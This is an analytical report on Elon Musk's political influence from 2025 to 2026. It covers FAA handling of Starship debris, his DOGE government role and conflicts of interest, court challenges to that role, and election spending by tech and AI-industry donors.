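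The main pilots' union asked the FAA to suspend Starship tests until investigators had found and corrected the cause of the previous explosion. The agency instead cleared the eighth flight on 26 February with the investigation still open, under a practice that dates from Trump's first term. Kelvin Coleman, who then ran its space office, later said staff had first confirmed that critical safety systems, such as the one that destroys a stray rocket, had worked. The eighth Starship also exploded, on 6 March. This time the FAA had warned pilots 100 minutes before launch, and the five or more planes in the debris zones left within minutes. The FAA reopened the airspace after half an hour because the Space Force said all the debris was down. The Space Force later acknowledged relying on computer modelling and not tracking the debris in real time.

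By the ninth flight, on 27 May, the FAA had become much more cautious. Britain had written to Washington about the danger to its Caribbean territories. Before lift-off, the agency closed a corridor stretching 1,600 nautical miles from the launch site, and it made SpaceX fly outside peak hours. Both parts of the rocket blew up, and the FAA said that no debris fell outside the closed area. The agency diverted one plane and held another for 24 minutes. These precautions came a little over four months after the January explosion, with one more failed flight in between. They protected passengers but disrupted airlines' schedules.

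That same month the FAA raised its annual limit on Starship launches in Texas from 5 to 25. The agency had published a draft assessment of 25 launches in 2024, while President Biden was in office and Whitaker ran the agency, so Musk's government role is unlikely to explain the proposal. His role could still have affected the final decision. Vogell and colleagues place that decision after months of cuts to federal agencies by Musk's DOGE, which may suggest that he had made the regulator less willing to resist him. Only five Starships flew in 2025, so the higher limit made no difference that year.

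### Oversight in 2026

In January 2026 the FAA warned pilots that rocket launches could "significantly reduce safety". ProPublica reported that this was the first of about 245 such alerts in two decades to address the danger rockets pose to aircraft. The agency maintained that its precautions made a catastrophe "extremely improbable".

In March the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) moved all launch companies onto a single set of rules, Part 450, which replaced four older ones. Part 450 sets safety targets and gives companies more choice about how to meet them. When a Starship booster failed on its return to Earth on 22 May, the FAA required SpaceX to lead an investigation, as Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026) reports. The FAA closed the case 52 days later, which allowed the next test to go ahead. By September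 it had licensed Starship's first flight to orbit, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Clears SpaceX For Starship 14 Flight*.

The public still can't see where the debris from the 2025 explosions landed. Vogell and Philip (2026) obtained a report on the January explosion through a freedom of information request, which they describe in *Club Med, a Disney Cruise and an Exploding Starship*. SpaceX had tracked the debris partly with videos that tourists filmed from cruise ships and a beach resort. The FAA redacted much of the report and refused to release information that would show where the pieces fell. SpaceX now plans up to 76 launches a year and has sought routes over Florida and Mexico, so many more passengers will depend on the agency's maps being right.

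### Telling reform from pressure

Many people with no stake in SpaceX think the FAA is too slow. Payload's *Lawmakers Direct GAO Review of FAA’s Part 450* reports that in February 2025 the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House science committee jointly asked for an independent review of licensing, after complaints from launch companies. Tom Marotta, a former FAA employee who runs a spaceport company, told Payload that the agency needed to decide faster, whether the answer was yes or no. Delay also slows safety improvements, because engineers learn from test flights and could never make a rocket reliable if the regulator required reliability before allowing any tests.

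The industry's safety record also supports its defenders, but only weakly, because it covers too few launches to rule out a risk well above what today's rules allow. The GAO counted 50 mishaps in 433 commercial launches between 2000 and early 2023, none of which killed or seriously injured a member of the public. If every launch had carried exactly the risk that today's rules allow, the expected number of casualties would be about 0.04. If the risk had been ten times higher, there would still have been about a 65 percent chance of seeing none. Starship is also far larger than most of the rockets in that count.

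SpaceX's argument about paperwork is fairly convincing for the control room and less so for the propellant farm, but it has little bearing on the debris. The FAA had licensed both flights that broke up over the Caribbean, and it cleared the second while still investigating the first. Faster approvals would not have protected planes from the debris, but closing the airspace beforehand probably would have. An agency that is too slow to approve small changes on the ground can still let a rocket fly again too soon.

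A justified reform would apply to every launch company, rest on reasons that outsiders can check, and keep existing limits on public risk unless someone openly argues for changing them. Part 450 mostly meets these criteria, even though the industry lobbied for it. Calling for an official's resignation days after a fine does not, because the demand is meant to punish one decision without changing the rules. It is worse when the person making it may soon influence the agency's staff and budget. Yet Musk did not control the officials above the FAA. He called Duffy "Sean Dummy" in October 2025 after Duffy opened SpaceX's Moon lander contract to rival companies, saying the project was behind schedule.

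Regulators can also act for political reasons. In October 2024 the California Coastal Commission voted against more SpaceX launches from a military base after some members criticised Musk's politics. SpaceX sued, and a federal judge let parts of the case proceed, finding enough evidence for the claim that the commission had targeted the company over Musk's support for Trump. The two sides settled in 2026 on sealed terms, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Settles Political Bias Suit Against California Agency*. A commission that refuses launches because of the owner's opinions abuses its power, as does an official who drops a fine to please him. If the FAA published the outcome of the 2024 fines, with its reasons, outsiders could judge whether it had treated SpaceX like any other company.

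## Elon Musk's work inside the US government in 2025

In September 2024, Musk, then a private citizen, called for the head of the FAA to resign. From January to May 2025, he worked for the president, who oversees the FAA. His role was harder to check than most public roles because government lawyers told judges that he had no authority to make decisions, while he and the president spoke as if he ran DOGE.

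### The rules for a special government employee

Congress created the category of special government employee in 1962 so that outside experts could work for the government briefly without giving up their other jobs. These employees may serve, with or without pay, for no more than 130 days in any 365-day period.

The main conflict-of-interest law, Section 208 of the federal criminal code, applies to special government employees such as Musk. It forbids them to take part "personally and substantially" in a matter that affects their financial interests, unless they get a waiver. Giving advice counts as taking part, even if someone else makes the final decision. But the law covers only particular matters, such as a contract, a lawsuit or an investigation, and generally not broad policy. If Musk had urged officials to drop a case against SpaceX, he would probably have committed a crime. He could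 probably have lawfully recommended staff cuts across the whole government, even though some of those employees regulated his companies.

*Calculating Risk* (2025), a memo by the Democratic minority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, has the fullest list of Musk's conflicts of interest. The staff found no sign that he had sold assets, withdrawn from any decision, received a waiver or filed a financial disclosure. The absence of a public disclosure is weak evidence that he didn't file one, because White House officials had said it would be confidential. Karoline Leavitt, the press secretary, said on 3 February 2025 that Musk would excuse himself if a conflict arose and had "abided by all applicable laws".

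This left Musk to judge his own conflicts of interest. Only federal prosecutors can bring charges under Section 208, and they answer to the president. The Office of Government Ethics advises officials on the law, and Trump fired its Senate-confirmed director a week after Leavitt's statement.

### Musk's authority on paper and in practice

On 20 January 2025 Trump signed an order that renamed the US Digital Service, a White House technology office, as the US DOGE Service. An administrator would report to the White House chief of staff and run a temporary unit inside the service until 4 July 2026, according to *State of New Mexico v. Musk*, a 2025 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia. The order was mostly about modernising software. In two more orders in February, Trump told agencies to consult DOGE officials about hiring, contracts and grants.

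Musk was never DOGE's administrator. A White House official told the court that he was a senior adviser with "no actual or formal authority to make government decisions himself". But Trump told Congress in March that Musk headed DOGE, and Musk took credit for its most drastic act, the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran American foreign aid. In February he posted, "We spent the weekend feeding USAID into the wood chipper."

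Such posts show that Musk claimed power, but not that officials had to obey him, and some didn't. On 22 February he announced that federal employees would have to list what they had done that week, and that he would treat silence as a resignation. The heads of the FBI and several departments told staff not to reply, and within two days the government's personnel office told agencies that replying was voluntary. In early March Trump told his cabinet that they, not Musk, controlled staffing in their departments. So a cabinet secretary who objected could stop Musk within days. USAID had no such protection, because its acting head, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, supported shrinking it.

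### Whether the role needed Senate confirmation

The Constitution's Appointments Clause requires the Senate to confirm the most senior federal officials, known as principal officers. Courts usually treat someone as an officer if they hold a continuing position and exercise significant authority, and as a principal officer if they answer only to the president. White House advisers don't need confirmation because, in theory, they only advise.

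Judges have disagreed about which description fits Musk. In February 2025 Judge Tanya Chutkan, in Washington, refused to restrain him immediately in a lawsuit brought by 14 Democratic-led states. ABA Journal reports that she saw legitimate questions about his authority but too little evidence of grave harm to the states.

On 18 March, Judge Theodore Chuang in Maryland ruled for 26 current and former USAID workers. He found that Musk had "firm control over DOGE" and had probably needed Senate confirmation, according to The Fiscal Times' *DOGE Dismantling of USAID Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2025). Chuang barred DOGE from firing USAID staff or ending contracts without approval from an official with legal authority there. CBS News quoted him as writing that the Constitution's Appointments Clause would become "nothing more than a technical formality" if presidents could let advisers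 bypass appointed officers.

An appeals court suspended Chuang's order on 28 March, ten days after he issued it, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Lifts DOGE Limits in Musk Fight at Aid Agency* (2025) reported. Judge A. Marvin Quattlebaum wrote that Musk had probably "functioned as an advisor to the president". All three judges agreed to suspend the order but differed on how strong the constitutional case was.

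Chutkan has since let the challenge in Washington go ahead twice, in May 2025 and March 2026. Judges must assume at that stage that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so neither ruling found that Musk broke the law. The government argued that the head of DOGE could not be an officer because no law had created the office. In her 2026 opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Chutkan called this argument "extraordinary". She wrote that judges have more reason to apply the Appointments Clause when a president invents a powerful post and fills it without the Senate.

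The government had a better argument based on a 1987 appeals court ruling that unappointed staff may plan and carry out layoffs as long as a properly appointed official has the final say. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether agency heads made their own decisions or followed Musk's orders.

Musk's testimony could help settle this, and in February 2026 Chuang ruled that lawyers for the USAID workers could question him under oath. The appeals court blocked the questioning a month later in a 2–1 decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026). The majority said the workers had not shown that other sources of evidence were inadequate, but might be able to later. Judge Roger Gregory dissented, writing that Musk and two former USAID officials appeared to be the only people who could supply the information.

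By early December 2026, 18 months after Musk left, no court appeared to have issued a final ruling on his government role. The states had dropped their suit. *Judge Allows Some Claims Against DOGE To Proceed* (Foretek, 2026) reports that four nonprofit groups continued theirs. According to Bloomberg Government's *State Officials End Case Over Elon Musk's US Government Role*, the groups told the judge that they still didn't know DOGE's formal status or where its staff had gone, while the Justice Department called the claims about Musk moot. If the groups win, the ruling could restrain future presidents, but it would do little for people who lost jobs or grants in 2025, because Judge Chutkan held that she had no power to review past firings or grant cancellations, which belong before other tribunals.

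The public has also struggled to see DOGE's records. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a dispute over a watchdog group's request for them. The Court will decide if the group may gather limited evidence on whether DOGE is an agency subject to the Freedom of Information Act, according to Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute*.

### How Senate staff reached $2.37 billion

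The Senate memo, dated 27 April 2025, counted 65 actual or potential actions by 11 federal agencies against Musk and his companies as of the day Trump took office. The staff could estimate dollar amounts for 40 of them, totaling at least $2.37 billion. Six matters account for nearly all of that total.

| Matter | Agency | How the staff priced it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's claims about Autopilot and Full Self-Driving | Justice Department | Twice Tesla's reported 2024 revenue from Full Self-Driving | $1.19 billion |
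| Racial harassment at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission | $300,000 for each of 1,540 Black workers | $462 million |
| Neuralink's statements about the safety of its implant | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | All the money Neuralink raised in 2023, plus one penalty | $281 million |
| Fire risks in Tesla's solar panels | SEC | Profits that Tesla might have to give up | About $235 million |
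| Musk's late disclosure of his Twitter shares | SEC | The $150 million he allegedly saved, plus one penalty | $150 million |
| SpaceX's alleged refusal to hire refugees | Justice Department | $4,610 for each of 10,000 people hired | $46 million |

The other 34 matters total about $3 million. Of the 40 actions with a dollar figure, 29 are workplace safety citations worth $713,114, less than 0.04% of the total. At least three of those citations came from state agencies in Washington and Nevada, which neither Trump nor DOGE controls. The count of 65 is therefore a poor measure of how much was at stake.

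The largest sum is also among the most speculative. The Justice Department had been investigating whether Tesla misled people about its driver-assistance systems, but it had not charged anyone. Federal law allows a criminal fine of twice the gain from an offence, so the staff doubled the $596 million in revenue that Tesla reported. This assumes that all of that revenue came from fraud. But the fine could be higher if prosecutors proved a long-running fraud, because the alleged misstatements go back to 2016.

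The SpaceX figure is even more doubtful. The penalty applies to each person an employer discriminates against, but the staff multiplied it by the number of people SpaceX hired, not the number it wrongly turned away. The Fremont figure also assumes that every Black worker was a victim and would receive the maximum.

A potential liability is money saved only if the company would have had to pay and then did not. The staff acknowledged that they had not assessed the strength of the evidence or the likely outcome of any case. Senator Richard Blumenthal's office announced the memo in *Blumenthal Exposes Billions in Legal Penalties & Fines*, which described sums Musk "may stand to avoid". But three months later, the same office's *The $21.7 Billion Blunder* (2025) stated that Musk and his companies "were able to avoid" at least $2.37 billion, which the memo does not show.

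The staff pointed out that the total could also be too low because it leaves out legal fees, the cost of changing how a factory or product works, and any new government contracts. It also leaves out 25 matters that the staff could not price, including eight NHTSA investigations, any of which could lead to an expensive recall.

### What happened to the cases

The Justice Department dropped its hiring case against SpaceX on 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so no later administration can bring the same case. The department gave no public reason. The Senate staff called the decision a windfall for SpaceX.

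But a federal judge in Texas had already halted the case in November 2023, after SpaceX argued under the same Appointments Clause that the official who was hearing it had been improperly appointed. The administration also wanted fewer refugees in the country, so it might have dropped a case brought on their behalf regardless of who owned the company.

An audit of Tesla by the Labor Department's anti-discrimination office also ended early. Trump had revoked the order that authorised such audits, which stopped them for every federal contractor. The National Labor Relations Board took steps in April 2025 to settle its case over SpaceX employees who lost their jobs after criticising Musk. A court had put that case on hold the previous year.

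Other cases against Musk and his companies continued. The SEC sued Musk over his Twitter shares six days before Trump's inauguration, and in late 2025 it opposed his request to dismiss the case. The racial harassment suit against Tesla also remained in court that year. Eleven days after Trump took office, the federal workplace safety agency fined Tesla $49,650 over a worker's electrocution in Texas. NHTSA opened new investigations of Tesla despite losing staff.

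It is harder to tell what happened to the rest. *Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (2025), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, cites a May 2025 count of more than 40 matters in which regulators had taken no public action for at least several months. Some of those may have been dropped, but the lack of public action is weak evidence of that. The SEC doesn't normally announce that it has closed an investigation without charges, and its investigations often last years. By December 2026 the Justice Department had apparently neither charged Tesla over its self-driving claims nor said that it had stopped investigating. That case makes up half of the $2.37 billion, so nobody outside the government can say whether Musk's companies have avoided most of the total.

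### Evidence of interference

No public evidence shows that Musk asked anyone to end a case against his companies. There is more evidence that he and DOGE worked on agencies that regulated those companies or bought from them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the strongest example of a conflict of interest. It would have helped to oversee X Money, a payment service that X was planning. Musk had written "Delete CFPB" in November 2024. In February 2025, according to a union's lawsuit cited in the Senate memo, he gained access to the bureau's headquarters and computer systems, and posted "CFPB RIP" hours later. Republicans had wanted to curb the bureau since its creation, so it would probably have been in trouble even without X Money. But Musk appears to have personally helped weaken a regulator of his own business, which conflict-of-interest rules are meant to prevent. It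 is less clear whether he broke Section 208, because prosecutors would have to show that dismantling an agency counted as a "particular matter".

A government contract with Musk's own company would more easily count as a violation of the law. The memo cites a Bloomberg report that DOGE staff visited the FAA in February 2025 and told employees who hesitated over changes to the agency's telecommunications that they would be reported to Musk. According to Warren's staff list, the FAA was leasing Starlink kits, had told staff to find tens of millions of dollars for Starlink, and had considered giving SpaceX a $2.4 billion contract held by Verizon. SpaceX denied trying to take over any existing contract. Several of these claims rest on anonymous sources, and Musk would have broken the law only if he took part himself.

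Most of the other evidence concerns broad cuts that also affected Musk's regulators. DOGE reportedly fired about 20 people in the Food and Drug Administration office that handled brain implants, several of whom had worked on Neuralink. But the agency moved to rehire medical device staff within days, which suggests carelessness more than targeting. Trump fired the inspector general whose office was investigating Neuralink's animal experiments, along with more than a dozen other inspectors general.

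The Warren list also cites a finding that Musk had business interests before more than 70 percent of the agencies DOGE targeted. So many agencies regulate his companies that almost any broad cut would have hit some of those agencies, so the overlap doesn't show intent. Because of such overlap, though, an official in Musk's position would normally sell the assets or stay out of the decisions. Warren's staff conceded that not every item on their list broke the law.

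### Claimed savings and independent estimates

Musk's original goal was to save $2 trillion, according to Axios' *Musk's real DOGE legacy will be decided by courts* (2025). DOGE claimed about $175 billion in savings when he left, but outside checks found far less. In August 2025 Politico examined $32.7 billion of claimed savings from cancelled contracts and could confirm only about $1.4 billion. One reason for the gap was that DOGE often counted the most a contract could have paid rather than what the government was likely to spend. Total federal spending rose by about 4 percent that fiscal year, mainly because of pensions, health care and interest, which DOGE hardly touched.

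Blumenthal's staff estimated that DOGE had wasted $21.7 billion by July 2025. Most of this, $14.8 billion, was pay for about 200,000 employees who agreed to resign and stopped working up to eight months before they left. The estimate leaves out the savings if those jobs stay empty, which would be at least $22 billion a year in pay, though the government would also lose the work those employees did.

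### The defence that Trump could dismiss him

Musk's defenders can point out that voters had a say in his appointment. Trump announced in September 2024 that he would put Musk in charge of an efficiency commission, and he won the election two months later. Every president relies on unelected advisers, and Trump could dismiss Musk at will. Musk left at the end of May 2025, when his 130-day appointment ran out. Within a week the two quarrelled publicly over Trump's tax and spending bill, and Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts.

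Musk kept his role only while the president wanted him there, and it ended on schedule. This is good evidence against the claim that he had seized control of the government. In July 2025 Congress also endorsed part of what DOGE had done by approving about $9 billion in cuts, mostly to foreign aid.

The president's power to remove Musk provided only limited accountability. Trump owed his election partly to Musk's donations, which gave Trump a reason to overlook Musk's conflicts of interest. The Senate confirms powerful officials so that they don't depend on the president's approval alone. Musk's departure also reversed very little. USAID closed on 1 July 2025, a month after he left, and litigation over his authority was still going on more than a year later.

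Trump's threat to cancel the contracts proved hard to carry out. The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2025 that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and found most of them vital to the Defense Department and NASA.

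## Election spending by technology executives, 2024 to 2026

Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 campaign, more than any other donor. During his quarrel with Trump in June 2025, he wrote on X, "Without me, Trump would have lost the election." In 2026 he spent far more, and his party lost both houses of Congress. Neither election result is a good measure of his influence, because money can affect politicians without changing who wins.

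### How US law permits unlimited spending

US law limits how much people can give to candidates but not how much they can spend independently. In 2026 an individual could give a candidate for Congress up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. In *Buckley v. Valeo*, the Supreme Court upheld limits on contributions but struck down limits on independent spending. It reasoned that a large contribution could be a bribe, or look like one, while advertising produced without the candidate's involvement is less useful to the candidate and so less likely to buy favours.

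In 2010, the Supreme Court extended this reasoning in *Citizens United v. FEC*, ruling 5–4 that corporations and unions could also spend without limit, reasoning that independent spending does not corrupt politicians or appear to. Two months later, in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court concluded that gifts to a group that only spends independently cannot corrupt anyone either, so the government may not limit them. This ruling created the super PAC. Billionaires, who could already buy unlimited advertisements, could now also give unlimited sums to professional organisations that pool money from many donors.

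A super PAC may not give money to a candidate or coordinate its advertising with one. But in March 2024 the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules, advised that campaigns could work with outside groups on door-to-door canvassing. Trump's campaign then relied on Musk's super PAC, America PAC, for much of its canvassing.

Super PACs have to name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit registered as a social welfare group, which usually doesn't have to reveal where it got the money. Critics call this dark money. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) lists nonprofits tied to the two parties' main Senate super PACs among the largest donors of 2026, at $137.9 million on the Republican side and $104 million on the Democratic side. *What the midterms told us about Elon Musk’s political influence* (Cameron, 2026) reports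 that Musk gave partly through a trust in his own name and a nonprofit he controls, United States of America Inc.

### The 2024 campaign and the Wisconsin court race

Most of Musk's 2024 election spending went to America PAC, which canvassed in the seven battleground states and gave $1 million a day to registered voters who had signed its petition. Another $20.5 million went to RBG PAC, whose advertisements likened Trump's position on abortion to that of the late justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. The group formed so late that it did not have to name Musk as its funder until a month after the election.

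Trump won all seven battleground states, but Musk's money probably wasn't the reason. Trump did better than in 2020 in nearly every state, and on average he gained less in the battlegrounds than nationally. The Democrats also campaigned hardest in the battlegrounds, so this comparison can't rule out a small effect, and a small effect might have been enough to change the outcome. Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin by less than two points each, and Kamala Harris would have become president if she had won all three.

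Musk next spent heavily in support of the losing candidate in Wisconsin's April 2025 Supreme Court election, which would decide whether liberals or conservatives held the court's majority. Tesla was suing the state at the time over a law that stops carmakers from owning dealerships. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million to help the conservative, Brad Schimel, and Musk handed two voters cheques for $1 million each. The liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, made Musk a central issue in her campaign and won by ten points. The following month Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending but would resume if he saw a reason to.

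### The 2026 midterms

Musk had given $445.6 million by 14 October 2026, according to the federal filings that Mesa cites. Stanciuc's *‘I’ve done enough’* (2026) describes a New York Times count of $474 million, which also includes about $16 million for state-level efforts. Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026) quotes the latest figure, Bloomberg's $486 million, which includes $41 million from the last days of the campaign. Bloomberg apparently added that $41 million to the earlier federal total. If so, including the state money would bring Musk's spending to about $500 million, not counting any dark money. Only Michael Bloomberg has spent more in one election cycle, on his own presidential campaign in 2020.

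The largest share of Musk's money went to the Senate race in Texas between Talarico and Ken Paxton, the state's Republican attorney general. Most of it went through the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Senate Republicans. Musk gave the fund $75 million on 9 September, and the next day it sent the same sum to a new group called Texas PAC. The fund passed on another $83 million from him two weeks later, according to ABC News' *How Elon Musk is bankrolling GOP’s hopes in Texas Senate race* (2026). Voters could not see Musk's role until the fund filed its report on 15 October, 36 days after the first gift and 19 days before the election.

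Estimates of Elon Musk's Texas spending range from $158 million to $224 million, mostly because they count different things. Birenbaum and Serrano (2026), in *Elon Musk gave $158 million to Senate GOP group helping Paxton*, put the figure for the Senate race at nearly $190 million when the filings came out.

| Estimate | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $158 million | ABC News | Money that passed through the Senate Leadership Fund to Texas PAC |
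| About $180 million | The Week | The Senate race, without a breakdown |
| Nearly $190 million | Birenbaum and Serrano | The Senate race, as known on 15 October |
| About $212 million | Stanciuc, from The New York Times | The Senate race, including America PAC's disclosed spending on it |
| About $224 million | Stanciuc, from The New York Times | The above, plus $12.3 million for other Texas political groups |

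Musk's trust also gave $10 million to another group supporting Paxton, which brings the first figure to $168 million. America PAC's canvassing and advertising probably account for most of the gap between that and $212 million. The best estimate for the Senate race is $212 million, because Musk provided much of America PAC's money and the PAC worked to elect Paxton.

Talarico became the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988, and Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott, whom Musk had also funded. Democrats gained nine Senate seats nationally and won the House. On 18 November Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" about the money and that its effect had been fairly minor, according to ABC News' *Musk regrets nearly $500 million midterm elections spending, says he's not MAGA* (2026). He also said "maybe it would have been much worse without that". He could be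 right, since he gave most heavily where Republicans were already in trouble.

Rival donors were part of the opposition to Musk, but not the largest part. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, spent $16.5 million of his $41.8 million on Talarico, less than a tenth of what Musk spent supporting Paxton. Talarico's own campaign raised $64 million between July and September, a record for a Senate race, compared with Paxton's $18 million. Given the limits on contributions to candidates, Talarico's money must have come from thousands of people. It also bought more advertising per dollar, since broadcasters must sell time to candidates at their lowest rates in the last weeks of a campaign and can charge super PACs much more.

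### Super PACs of the crypto and AI industries

Other technology executives and investors mostly gave through industry groups. The largest in AI is Leading the Future, which opposes strict state regulation of AI. Its main backers include Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which is also a major funder of Fairshake, the leading cryptocurrency super PAC. In *'He basically gets to steer a political party'*, Rogelberg (2026) attributes $116.4 million of midterm donations to the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $50 million to Brockman and his wife Anna. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections.

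Crypto and AI super PACs together spent $250 million, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The side they backed lost nine of the twelve competitive races that had a result by the morning after the election. The AI groups lost their biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", though it had an obvious interest in that reading.

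Fairshake instead advertised a success rate of about 92 percent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains how both descriptions can be true. Fairshake spread small sums across 74 races that its candidates were almost certain to win, and they won all of them. Its candidates won ten of the 18 competitive races, but about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost. That money included most of the $64 million that the crypto industry spent trying to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio from returning to the Senate.

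The AI groups concentrated on primaries. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on them. Of that, $21.3 million went to one Democratic primary in New York, where Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who wrote a state AI safety bill, and Public First supported him. Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

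The Intercept found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. The Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in spring 2025 and could not decide enforcement cases for at least the rest of that year.

### What campaign money does to votes

Musk's losses would not have surprised many political scientists. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), combined 49 field experiments in which campaigns contacted a random subset of voters. Their best estimate was that contact had no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Most voters already lean towards a party by then and have heard plenty about the candidates. Campaigns sometimes persuaded people months beforehand, but the effect usually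 faded by election day.

Most of those experiments tested canvassing, phone calls and letters, but the money in Texas went largely to television. John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw found in a 2022 study that television advertising wins some votes, and more in races for lower offices than for president. The effects are small, however, and depend on having an advertising advantage over the other side. Total advertising spending in the Texas race passed $500 million, so another million dollars probably changed very few minds.

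Turnout is easier to influence than vote choice. Many field experiments have found that face-to-face canvassing makes people more likely to vote, though the effect is smaller in high-profile elections. America PAC's search for Trump supporters who rarely vote was therefore a more promising use of Musk's money than advertising, but no public experiment shows how many extra votes it produced.

Research on legislators' votes also suggests that contributions buy little influence. In a 2003 article, *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?*, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder asked why companies gave so little if contributions could buy policies worth billions. They reviewed about 40 studies of votes in Congress. In three out of four cases, contributions had no statistically significant effect or had the opposite of the expected effect. Legislators' own views, their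 parties and their voters explained far more. The article concluded that most people give for the same reasons they take part in politics in other ways, rather than as an investment.

This is good evidence against the idea that donors routinely buy votes in Congress, but weaker evidence about Musk. The studies covered a period when nearly all contributions were small and limited by law. They also used data on recorded votes, which would not show whether a donor had persuaded a committee chair never to hold a vote.

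### Access, deterrence and nominations

A donor's win rate doesn't measure any effect on how politicians behave in office, and it can mislead even about elections. Donors choose their races, so those who back only safe candidates will look more powerful than those who try to rescue weak ones, regardless of what effect their money has.

The evidence is strongest on donors' access to officials. In a 2016 study, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings between legislators and local campaigners. The requests randomly described the campaigners as either constituents or donors. Senior officials were three to four times more likely to make themselves available when their offices believed the campaigners were donors. A meeting gives donors a chance to make their case, which other people get less often, but it does not guarantee a policy.

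Musk got a role in the government he had helped to elect. Shortly before the midterms, Trump said he would protect Musk if Democrats investigated him, Stanciuc reports. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a super PAC that supports Trump, who can't run for president again, so the donation was probably not meant to help him win another election. It is hard to find out what donors do with their access to politicians. In Texas, Hinojosa sued to obtain the full text of Musk's correspondence with Abbott's office, which runs to over 1,000 pages, according to Mesa. A judge ruled for her in October, but an appeals court put the order on hold, so voters went to the polls without seeing the full text.

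A legislator may avoid offending someone who can spend $200 million on a single race, even if that person usually loses. In December 2024 Musk posted more than a hundred times against a bipartisan bill to fund the government and said that anyone who voted for it deserved to lose their seat. Republican leaders abandoned the bill within a day, though Trump had also come out against it. In mid-2025 Musk threatened to unseat Republicans who voted for Trump's tax and spending bill, and nearly all of them voted for it anyway. Republicans apparently feared Trump more, so Musk's threats probably work best when the president agrees with him.

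The crypto industry may have had more success. In 2024 Fairshake spent about $40 million to defeat Brown, who then chaired the Senate Banking Committee. The next year, 18 Democratic senators voted for a law the industry wanted on stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. Some may simply have thought it was a good law. White argues that much of the super PACs' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the 2026 results have weakened it.

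**Nominations.** Money is more likely to affect the result in primaries, where every candidate belongs to the same party and voters often know little about them. In 2021 and 2022 Thiel gave a total of $15 million to a super PAC for JD Vance, a former employee who had never held office. Vance won Ohio's Republican Senate primary in May 2022 with 32 percent of the vote, though Trump's endorsement probably mattered more than the money. He became vice president less than three years later. In 2026 crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries, $30.8 million of it on winners. Musk gave $10 million to support Nate Morris for the Senate in Kentucky, but Andy Barr, whom the crypto groups backed, won the nomination.

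Musk's money may also have affected nominations. The Senate Leadership Fund had supported Paxton's rival, Senator John Cornyn, in the Texas primary, partly because it estimated that electing Paxton would cost $150 million to $200 million. Musk then paid roughly that sum. If parties come to expect a donor to cover such costs, they have less reason to avoid risky nominees.

Rogelberg quotes the political scientist Alex Keena, who thinks money mainly determines which issues a party talks about. Keena said Musk "basically gets to steer a political party." This overstates Musk's power, since Republicans passed the tax bill despite his objections. But a count of wins would not capture influence over a party's agenda, which researchers have found much harder to measure than votes.

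### What the public thinks

In a February 2025 Quinnipiac University poll, 55 percent of voters said Musk had too much power in making decisions affecting the United States, 36 percent said he had about the right amount and 3 percent said too little. He was working in the government at the time, so the answers probably reflect views of DOGE more than of his donations.

Pollsters have found similar attitudes towards other executives. In a January 2025 AP-NORC Center poll, about six in ten adults said it was bad for a president to rely on billionaires for advice about government policy, and about one in ten said it was good. Around the same time, Pew Research Center asked about the men rather than their power, and found that 54 percent of Americans had an unfavourable view of Musk and 67 percent had an unfavourable view of Zuckerberg. In a February 2024 Pew survey, 78 percent said social media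 companies had too much power and influence in politics.

In a July 2023 Pew poll, 72 percent of respondents said there should be limits on how much individuals and organisations can spend on political campaigns, while 11 percent said they should be free to spend as much as they want. All these polls predate the 2026 midterms. People can also disapprove of Musk's influence but like him in other respects, and Mesa notes that many Texas voters still admire him as an entrepreneur.

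### Donation limits, disclosure and free speech

The free-speech objection to limits is stronger than critics of big donors often admit. Reaching millions of people costs money, and the legislators who would write the limits are incumbents, who benefit if challengers can't raise enough to become known. In 1968 a handful of rich donors paid for much of Eugene McCarthy's campaign against President Johnson over the Vietnam War, and small contributions might not have come in fast enough to replace their money. Research on persuasion also supports the objection, because if money changes few votes, limits would restrict speech without making elections much fairer.

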